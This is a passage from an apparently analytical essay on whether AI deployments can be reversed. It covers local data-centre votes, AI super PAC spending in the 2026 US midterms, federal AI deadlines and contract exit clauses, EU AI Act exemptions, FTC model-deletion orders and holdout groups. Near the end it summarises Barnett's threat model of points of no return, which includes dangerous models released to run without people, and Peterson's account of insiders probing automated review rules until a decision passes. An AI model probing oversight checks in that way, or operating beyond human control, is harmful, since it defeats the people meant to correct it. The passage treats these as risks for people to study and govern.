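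AI users also lose almost nothing by voting against a data centre. Someone in Perry can help block one and still use ChatGPT, which runs on computers elsewhere. If enough towns did the same, AI companies would run short of computing power, and users might eventually face higher prices or stricter limits. But no single town's vote would cause that, so even people who depend on AI have little reason to vote for a data centre nearby.

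These votes therefore limit how fast AI can grow but do little to remove systems already in use. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity.

### Whether the economy depends on AI investment

In November 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that reversing AI investment would risk a recession. If he is right, the national economy depends on that investment, so even people who never use AI have a reason to protect it, and that reason gets stronger as more data centres are built.

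An estimate by the economist Jason Furman from November 2026 suggests that the dependency is much smaller. He calculated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the stock market boom that came with it. Companies spend far more than this, but most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that buys imported equipment, the project adds only $30 million to American output.

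If moratoriums stopped 45 per cent of the building and the benefit shrank in proportion, the loss would be roughly 0.14 per cent of GDP. This crude calculation suggests that a pause in construction alone would not cause a recession. A crash in share prices might do more damage, since people spend less when their savings lose value. Investors could easily react to more than the lost construction. Sacks's warning is therefore more plausible for a sudden collapse of confidence than for a gradual slowdown.

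Either way, the argument is about building data centres. A regulator could withdraw a harmful model, or an agency could drop its fraud score, without stopping any of that construction.

### Campaign money before the midterms

The AI industry was trying to influence policy before it spent heavily on elections. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to, came up in 15 of the interviews. The study relied on the experts' impressions of what companies did and didn't measure how much those efforts changed the law.

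In August 2025, investors and OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network with large donations from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. This split is close to the divided industry that Callander had hoped for.

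Totals for AI-related political money vary with what people count. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Some of that money was still unspent on election day. Gage, using federal filings up to 6 November, counts $72.3 million in spending: $27.9 million by groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups favouring safety rules or attacking the industry's influence. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

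The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter.

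Some ads funded by AI super PACs appealed to party loyalty rather than asking voters to defend AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". If AI users were a voting bloc like pensioners, an industry group would have good reason to tell them instead that their chatbots were at risk.

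### How the candidates did

Gage gives the general-election results for the main groups:

| Group | What it wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one national law | Lost all three competitive races it entered, and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

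The third result looks more overwhelming than it is. The two groups had ten targets between them, counting once the senator who appears on both lists, and nine were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so most of those Republicans might have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI.

Public First's results are better evidence that party mattered more than AI. It backed candidates in both parties for the same reason, but the Democrats won and most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

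Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records favourable to rapid AI adoption. This is little evidence that those records contributed to their defeats unless we also know how common such records were among Republicans who kept their seats.

Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines a claim that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, had backed winners in about 92 per cent of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It spent about half of its $154.5 million on candidates who lost. This somewhat weakens the warning Callander drew from crypto's spending in 2024.

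White adds that much of crypto's power in Congress comes from politicians' fear of it, and one bad election can reduce that fear. Spending on safe seats still rewards legislators who will be in office anyway. An industry can also keep setting the agenda through meetings and expert advice after its candidates lose.

### How much voters cared

Polls differed widely on whether AI affected people's votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1 per cent (quoted in Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

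These results may be compatible. Nearly all people may choose the cost of living or the president when they have to pick the one issue that mattered most, but the same people could truthfully call AI a major factor when asked about each issue in turn. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

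The election winners' next actions may matter more for AI policy than the reasons they won. In *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), Morrison Foerster put the Democrats on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 in the House, and said it expected AI and data centres to be prominent in their investigations. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale also expected more oversight and enforcement, and advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. That advice is sensible for a client, but if many companies follow it, regulators may have fewer commitments to hold companies to.

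Hashim argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, because the industry's election losses will make members of Congress less afraid of the industry. He expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in the first few months of 2027. President Trump would still have to sign it. Hashim also made the forecast the morning after the election, when it was easy to overestimate what the winners would do.

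### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

The public is less divided by party on AI than on many issues, but the divide may be growing. In early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. The gap grew from 5 points to 22, though differences between the two pollsters' methods could explain some of the increase.

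YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (September 2026) also shows a wide partisan gap, with 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks very serious. In Pew's June survey, which Roser cites, the gap in concern was only 7 points. Democrats and Republicans thus seem to differ more about how serious the danger is than about whether there is anything to worry about.

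Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of adults trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of left-right ideology on support for regulation across the seven countries they surveyed. Their survey took place before the midterm campaign, and most respondents were not American.

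In Congress, the parties divide mainly over data centres. Newsweek rated members from 1 for sceptics to 5 for boosters and found the parties' averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. But CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed having a data centre nearby.

If AI becomes a party issue, control of Congress could determine which rules last. As with Britain's pension plans, AI rules might never last long enough to gain strong defenders, and companies might delay complying with a law they expect the next government to repeal.

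### Which findings fit which kind of feedback

The data-centre votes are the best example of self-undermining feedback. Companies built data centres to meet demand for AI, the construction burdened particular places, and residents organised against further building. Young adults' growing hostility may be another example, if it comes from living with AI. The 2023 jump in concern is a weaker example because it came before most people had much experience of chatbots.

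Self-reinforcing feedback is clearer among investors and companies than among the public. AI's commercial success gave a few people both the money to fund Leading the Future and a reason to do it. Sacks's argument also becomes more persuasive as investment grows. Heavy users' better opinion of AI would be another example if using AI had caused it, but nobody has shown that. Public First is harder to classify because Anthropic's money also comes from selling AI, but the company spent it on demanding stricter rules.

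Americans have not yet had to choose between a safety law and a product they use every day. They might not have to under Hashim's expected bill either, since a regulator could refuse to approve a new model before anyone relies on it.

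## Laws and contracts meant to keep AI deployments reversible

It is too late to require pre-release approval for AI systems already in use. Legislators and agencies instead use end dates, deadlines to fix a system or stop using it, exit terms with suppliers, recall powers, and orders to delete a model. Nearly all of these measures have exemptions, which often determine how much the measures achieve.

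### End dates

A *sunset clause* ends a law or permission on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep it, and opponents can end it just by blocking that vote.

US states tried this on a large scale. In 1976 Colorado set end dates for its regulatory agencies, and by the early 1980s some 35 other states had passed similar laws. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in a 1990 survey that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews these laws required took up a lot of legislators' time.

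End dates gave Congress repeated chances to reconsider American surveillance powers. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with 16 provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept an end date for section 215, which let investigators demand business records, and then renewed that section several times. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had been secretly using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When the section next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then revived it in a form that ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020 and Congress did not renew it, although investigators could still use it in cases begun earlier.

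For more than a decade the end date changed very little, and critics could use it only once they had evidence. A sunset clause on the hypothetical benefits agency's fraud score would work the same way. If nobody had kept a holdout group, the committee would know no more at the end date than before, and would probably renew the score.

In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told US federal agencies to set criteria for ending the use of an AI system "where practicable". These criteria might include rising costs or worsening performance. They are weaker than a fixed end date because somebody has to notice the change and raise the matter, and the people best placed to notice are often the ones who run the system.

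### The deadline of April 2026

OMB set a firmer rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document safeguards for each such use, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that fell short. The Biden administration had set a similar deadline for December 2024, so agencies had about two years to prepare.

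Agencies could also avoid the rule in some cases. Small, short pilots were exempt. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risk or obstruct critical work. The agency could also decide that a particular use was not high-impact, even if it belonged to a category that OMB presumed to be.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what happened when journalists asked 28 agencies about the deadline and checked their published lists:

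| Agency | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented safeguards for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| State | Retired one pilot; listed no appeal process for its other two uses |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short; kept one |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; the one it kept still lacked an independent review |
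| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system; its remaining use did not yet comply |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

There were five identifiable withdrawals, plus an unknown number at Labor and NASA. FedScoop found that waivers were rare. There was no list of extensions, because agencies that needed more time mostly missed the deadline. The public learned least about some of the uses that most worried critics, including Homeland Security's use of the Mobile Fortify app to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

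Agencies relabelled more AI systems than they withdrew. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and called 12 per cent of them, or roughly 430, high-impact. They overruled OMB's presumption that another 110 were high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the list at the Brookings Institution, found that many agencies justified this by saying that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on the feedback model of predictive policing and later on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it would be much easier to judge whether AI played any part in the decision.

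The fraud score shows how open to interpretation the test is. The agency pays the 95,000 unflagged claims without anyone opening them, because their scores were low. It could still argue that the score is never the principal basis for a decision, because officers decide every claim that the score flags. OMB's definition can cover a system even when a person oversees it, but the agency judges whether the definition covers its own system.

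Some relabelling is surely right, since an office assistant that drafts emails doesn't decide anyone's rights. Even so, the high-impact category may be narrowing. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). A month later, a watchdog told the Small Business Administration, which had listed no high-impact uses, to classify its AI better (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

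Although there were few withdrawals, the deadline may still have worked by making many agencies test systems they would otherwise have left alone. The lists don't show whether it did, because they record only that an agency filled in a field about testing, not whether the testing was any good.

### Exit terms in contracts

OMB's purchasing rules deal with dependency more directly, by requiring agencies to write protections against lock-in into their AI contracts. These include the right to move data and models elsewhere, rights to code the supplier writes for them, and a duty on the supplier to pass on its knowledge. Agencies must also be able to test a system on data the supplier has not seen, and OMB wants those data to resemble live cases as closely as possible. That is sensible for most purposes, but if the system has already altered the live cases, the test data will be distorted in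 the same way.

The rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. They did not initially cover the near-free offers to federal agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in August 2025. National security systems are exempt, so the rules do not cover the classified work for which the Pentagon depended on Claude.

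In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, added a standard contract clause for language models. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, while the June draft allowed a suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The law firm Wiley says in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

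Suppliers won concessions too. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June draft that required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. The final clause caps what a supplier owes towards decommissioning after such a termination at 25 per cent of the order's value. If an agency has a $4 million order and removing the model costs $3 million, the supplier pays at most $1 million and the agency pays the rest. The agency can stop using the model at any time, but it may hesitate because of the cost.

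The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, goes further in some respects. A cloud customer can give two months' notice and must then normally be able to move within 30 days, though a provider that finds this technically unfeasible can take up to seven months. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch at all. But a customer that moves its data still has to rebuild anything it had tailored to the old model, as Palantir did with Maven's prompts and workflows.

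Banks have a stricter duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. For any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function, a bank must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently, and identify alternatives. The contract must oblige the supplier to keep the service running during a transition. Neither law has been in force long enough to show whether customers leave suppliers more often.

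Testing is the most useful part of DORA's approach. A contractual right to leave can go unused for years, and the staff who know how to use it can move on in that time. If the Post Office had needed to rehearse leaving Horizon every few years, it would have discovered much earlier that it lacked the rights to the core software. But rehearsals cost money, and a bank can run one on paper without actually switching systems. For a fraud score, a real rehearsal might mean processing one week's claims without the score every year, which would also produce some of the evidence that a holdout provides.

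### Recall powers and the systems they miss

The EU's AI Act regulates AI much like other products. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules and endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. A recall can mean disabling software that customers already use. The authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

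On paper, this power is much stronger than anything in the American memos, but it has almost no track record because most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

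The delay also affects which existing systems are exempt from the rules. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it tied this exemption to the new starting dates. It also explained that if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model would be exempt too, as long as the design stayed the same.

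Suppose two companies make software that ranks job applicants. One sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 and the other on 3 December. Under those terms, the later company must meet every high-risk requirement from its first sale, while the earlier one can keep selling the same product to private employers for years without meeting them. If compliance costs €300,000 and a company could make the cutoff by skipping three months of testing, skipping the testing would save it €300,000.

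A smaller exemption in the same law does less damage because it expires. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. A system that reached the market on 1 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while one that arrived a day later had to comply immediately. Article 111 sets a similar deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for systems that only private customers use.

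An exemption that lasts until the design changes also discourages improvement. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 and its later amendments set stricter limits for new power plants than for old ones. In a 2006 review of such rules, the economist Robert Stavins found that they can slow the replacement of old equipment and even increase pollution for a time. A company with an exempt hiring system could likewise have a reason not to fix a bias problem if the fix required a significant redesign, since that would end the exemption.

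The exemption may also weaken the recall power. As worded, Article 111 exempts these systems from everything in the Act except the prohibitions, so an authority might have to use data protection or product safety law to remove one. Courts have not settled this. Outright bans apply more clearly to existing systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the EU has since 2 December 2026 banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, including those already in use.

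Grandfathering has decent justifications. Developers cannot design for rules that don't exist yet, and a hospital may not be able to replace a working system overnight. Exempting existing users also removes a bill's most likely opponents. But exemptions can last for decades, as some uses of the Social Security number that the US Congress exempted in 1974 have. An exemption that expires would give companies time to adapt without indefinitely rewarding a rush to market.

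### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has sometimes tried to take away the advantage companies gain by moving early. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the pictures, as well as pictures from closed accounts. In 2022 the agency obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

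A fine alone can leave the offence profitable. For example, a company might pay $5 million for misusing data but keep a $50 million model trained on it. Deleting the model removes that gain, and other companies can expect the same penalty.

So far the FTC has ordered companies to delete models mostly where little depended on them. Everalbum had already closed its app. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in its shops in 2020, and in 2023 accepted a five-year ban on the technology and an order to delete related models. The FTC does not seem to have ordered any company to delete a widely used language model. Doing so would also hurt thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong, and they would complain to the judge or regulator. The remedy is probably most credible in a product's first year, before other firms have built on it. How completely a developer can remove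 the influence of particular data without deleting the whole model is a technical question.

### Compliance systems that a later government inherits

All these devices depend on the good faith of the people who use them later. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers what happens if those people act in bad faith. Governments that want to use language models in administration need a way to check the output, so they create thresholds, standard forms and review rules that sort actions into "pass" and "flag". Peterson calls the resulting boundary the *alignment surface*. It makes blatant abuse easier to detect, but a new government can also study it from the inside, submitting successive versions of a decision to learn which ones pass.

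His example is a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. In an ordinary agency, the leader has to persuade many officials, any of whom may refuse or talk to a journalist. If review is automated, a small team can keep rewriting the justification until it passes, then reuse it in thousands of cases.

In Peterson's main model, the chance that such a government finds a harmful action that passes review, and that lasts long enough to matter, is

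p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

Here x is the share of administration that runs through the system, s is how standardised the review is, μ₀ is the risk without the system, and η is how easily insiders can exploit it. With μ₀ = 0.1 and η = 1, the chance is about 26 per cent if x is 0.5 and s is 0.4, and about 52 per cent if both rise to 0.8. Safeguards that halve η then lower it to 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Peterson does not estimate real ones.

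Standardisation also reduces open abuse, so total risk may fall before it rises. Early rules expose obvious violations, while later ones add less protection but still make the boundary easier to learn. A crisis can push a government past the point where risk starts to rise, because it needs to handle more cases quickly and can expand automation faster than it can set up courts or independent reviewers. In an extension of the model, a later democratic government repairs only part of the system because rebuilding the rest doesn't seem worth the effort.

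The argument has no data behind it yet, and it depends on the rules leaving plenty of grey area. Peterson concedes that the danger could disappear if standardisation clarified the law quickly enough. Still, the "principal basis" test is a mild example of the mechanism. Agencies learned within a year which phrase took a system out of the high-impact category, without a change of government and, as far as anyone has shown, without bad intentions.

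Peterson separates auditability, which helps outsiders see what officials did, from standardisation that lets insiders reuse a successful trick. He would limit how many versions an official can submit, keep reviewers separate from the people who carry out decisions, and make it quick to challenge and reverse a bad one. He does not recommend less record-keeping.

### The case for making oversight durable

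Most of the American measures are themselves easy to reverse. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, contrast that order with the EU's AI Act, which they expected to be difficult to amend. OMB can also replace its memos, as it did in 2025. GSA issued its clause as a deviation from its own regulations and can rescind it without formal rulemaking. A supplier that dislikes one of these rules may only have to wait for the next administration to drop it.

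In a 2012 paper on climate change, *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore and colleagues argued for the opposite approach. They argued that societies keep putting off costs even when they know that delay will hurt them, so governments should adopt policies that constrain their future selves. They suggested asking what would make a policy immediately hard to reverse, what would strengthen its support over time, and what would bring more people into it. A policy with these properties could start small. Reformers who take this approach use policy feedback deliberately, to try to give a climate rule the durability that Social Security acquired over several decades.

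An AI law could create an inspectorate with its own statute and budget, or give claimants a right to compensation when a fraud score wrongly delays their claims. Claimants and their lawyers would then have a financial reason to defend the inspections. Virginia's limits on facial recognition had no such defenders and lasted a year.

A lasting push to cut emissions is unlikely to be a mistake, because nearly everyone who accepts that climate change is a problem agrees that emissions should fall. There is much less agreement, however, on which AI rules work, and a bad rule with strong backing would be as hard to remove as a bad AI system. Kolt and colleagues therefore want early action followed by rules that adapt as evidence arrives, while the broad goals stay the same. To allow for this, the AI Act lets the Commission update some provisions without a new law, though they point out that it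 leaves unclear what evidence would justify a change.

The Act also proved less durable than it looked. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and legislators postponed its central obligations less than two years later. Those obligations had few defenders because no inspector had yet enforced them and no citizen had benefited from them, while the companies that faced the costs were already organised. By Levin and colleagues' reasoning, a long period before a rule takes effect endangers the rule, however hard the law is to amend.

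A legislature could reduce the conflict between durability and reversibility by making the inspectors, the records and the right to appeal permanent, while giving each AI system a permission that expires. Peterson's warning would still apply to the inspectors' methods, which should vary enough that nobody can learn to pass inspections by rote. OMB has done nearly the reverse. Its council of chief AI officers, which coordinates the safeguards across government, expires in 2030 unless OMB's director extends it, but the systems those officers oversee have no fixed end date.

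## What can and cannot be undone in practice

An end date or an exit clause gives a legislature the right to drop a fraud score. The agency still has to arrange for officers who can screen claims by hand and for evidence of whether the score helped, preferably before the system goes live.

### Keeping a comparison group

In the invented benefits agency, the committee could not tell whether the 500 frauds caught using the score were out of 2,000 or out of 600. Suppose the agency had also investigated a random 1,000 of its 100,000 claims each year. If staff found 20 frauds in that sample, the best estimate for the whole year would be 2,000, and the true number would probably lie between about 1,100 and 2,900. That range is wide, but it does not include 600. The score would have flagged about 50 of the sampled claims anyway, so the sample would add about 950 checks to the usual 5,000, an increase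 of about a fifth.

The same holdout could show whether officers do better without the score. Before investigating the claims or seeing their scores, officers could mark the 50 they found most suspicious. In one year the score might catch 5 of the 20 frauds and the officers 3, a difference that could easily be luck. After five years the totals might be 25 and 15, which would give the committee some evidence. An agency that starts this comparison only when the committee asks will need another five years to collect it.

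Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculated how many women should go without the pre-eclampsia score. They imagined a health service that updates the score every five years and sees 400,000 pregnancies between updates. The best holdout set was 10,271 women, or 2.6 per cent. They estimated that going without the score would cause at most a few dozen extra cases among these women, compared with more than 8,000 cases expected overall. They used synthetic data, and nobody has tried this on real patients.

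Larger populations need a smaller share of people in the holdout. If the score's error shrinks in the usual way as data accumulate, four times as many pregnancies would require only twice as many women in the holdout.

The ethical objection is that these women lose a useful tool for other people's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout the updated score becomes less accurate for everyone. They accept that doctors must use a less accurate score where leaving even one patient without a score would be intolerable. The objection also depends on the tool being useful. In the Welsh trial, emergency admissions rose once practices had the software, so patients still waiting for it may have been better off.

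The benefits agency would face a different objection, because it would investigate about 980 honest people a year without any reason to suspect them. It could reduce the harm by paying them first and checking afterwards.

A holdout can also lose its value if staff learn how the score behaves and apply the same habits to cases without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving some staff only holdout cases. That would not help if claimants everywhere had already changed how they fill in the form. Still, a holdout gives an auditor some data that the score did not shape, which even complete records from a stable model cannot provide.

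### Staff who can still do the work

Airlines have dealt for decades with pilots losing manual flying skills because they rely on autopilot. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often.

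Practice may matter most for judgement. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. Screening claims is almost entirely judgement of this kind. The colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill doctors lose when they use AI, but an agency can't assume that its officers will keep their skills.

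Hospitals have paper procedures for when their computers fail, but these often work badly. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 American safety reports from such periods. In 46 per cent of them, staff had not followed the procedures or had none to follow. People file these reports when something goes wrong, so the true failure rate is surely lower. Paper plans also tend to assume a short interruption. After criminals attacked the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, restoring them all took about four months.

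Keeping a full manual team is expensive. If reading a claim takes 15 minutes, reading all 100,000 takes about 16 full-time officers, or £640,000 a year at £40,000 each, which might cancel out the savings from the score. Reading only the 1,000 holdout claims takes 250 hours, or 25 hours each for ten officers. The agency still could not return to manual screening immediately, but it would have ten people able to train the rest.

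### Starting in a few offices

Suppose the score would save £2 million a year across 40 offices, and the agency introduces it in ten offices every six months. The agency would save £1.5 million less than if all 40 had started at once. But while the first ten try the score, the other 30 still screen by hand, so the agency can compare the two groups. If the agency stops, those 30 can carry on as before.

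The agency should choose the order of offices at random, as the Welsh trial did, or the most eager offices will go first and make the score look good. Even then, as Rodemann and colleagues warn, results from an early stage can mislead if people elsewhere react differently.

It also helps to decide in advance what result would stop the rollout, because by the second stage managers will have praised the score in public and may find reasons to excuse a bad result. The agency might, for example, stop adding offices if fewer than 7 per cent of flagged claims turned out to be fraudulent, or if honest claimants in any group waited a week longer than before.

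Limits set in advance can end something popular. In 2002, an American trial of combined hormone therapy with 16,608 women stopped about three years early because breast cancer cases had crossed such a limit. Millions of women were taking the drugs, and prescriptions soon fell sharply. But an independent board was monitoring that trial's data, and a rule applied by the score's own managers would probably be much weaker.

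### Preserving retired models

Withdrawing a model can also be a mistake. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model.

The largest published models take up about a terabyte, which costs roughly $25 a month to store. Keeping a model available to customers costs far more, and Anthropic did not promise to do that. The promise makes it possible to bring a model back, or to test an old one when investigating its past decisions, but it doesn't bring back the software and habits that people had built around the model. A company that bought Anthropic's assets after a bankruptcy would not be obliged to honour the promise.

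Preserving a model's weights also makes it harder to get rid of the model for good. If a company keeps the weights of a harmful model, someone could steal them, or the company could decide to use the model again.

### Weights, copies and ideas

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. Governments could therefore prevent the training of a dangerous model much more easily than they could control its use afterwards.

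Nobody can recall published weights, and sharing them only with a limited group may not keep them from spreading. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies but never regained control of the model.

A government could still forbid hospitals, banks and its own agencies to use a model after its weights are published, and most of them would obey. Publication is most dangerous when a few people who ignore the law could use the model to do enormous harm, which is unlikely with a fraud-scoring model. Publication also protects users from a supplier's decisions. People who loved GPT-4o could have kept it if OpenAI had published the weights.

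It is also hard to prove that an unpublished model is gone. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and Barnett, writing about rival states that would each want proof, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The problem is less serious for the Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders, because a company gains little from secretly keeping a model it cannot openly sell, and an employee might report the violation.

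Published research may be the hardest to take back. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years at the low end of that range, or about three in two years at the high end.

Some knowledge fades when people stop using it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends so much on unwritten skill that the world could partly forget how to do it. AI seems harder to forget, because much of it is in code and weights that can be copied.

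### Barnett's ratings

Barnett's 15 developments fall into four groups:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult | Almost impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI chips | Monitoring of chips fails | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Limits on training | | Training spreads across many sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need less training |
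| Dangerous models | | | Somebody creates one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; enforcement is weak | Society depends on AI and the public supports it; geopolitics changes | |

These ratings are his own judgement. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

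Barnett thinks dependence on AI is hard to reverse because, as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, it becomes more obvious what people would lose by restraining it. Investors will also have spent money on the assumption that AI keeps improving. But he thinks job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI. He would also let people keep using existing models that are not dangerous, which would make a halt much less painful. This seems right, and American opinion supports him so far, since people have not become less worried about AI as its use has spread.

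Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and so recommends acting early. Kolt and colleagues make a similar case using pandemics, where closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Taken alone, this reasoning could justify restricting almost any new technology, so it matters a great deal how burdensome the early action is. Barnett's immediate proposals, such as keeping track of AI chips, are much less burdensome than a halt.

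### Losing influence without deciding to

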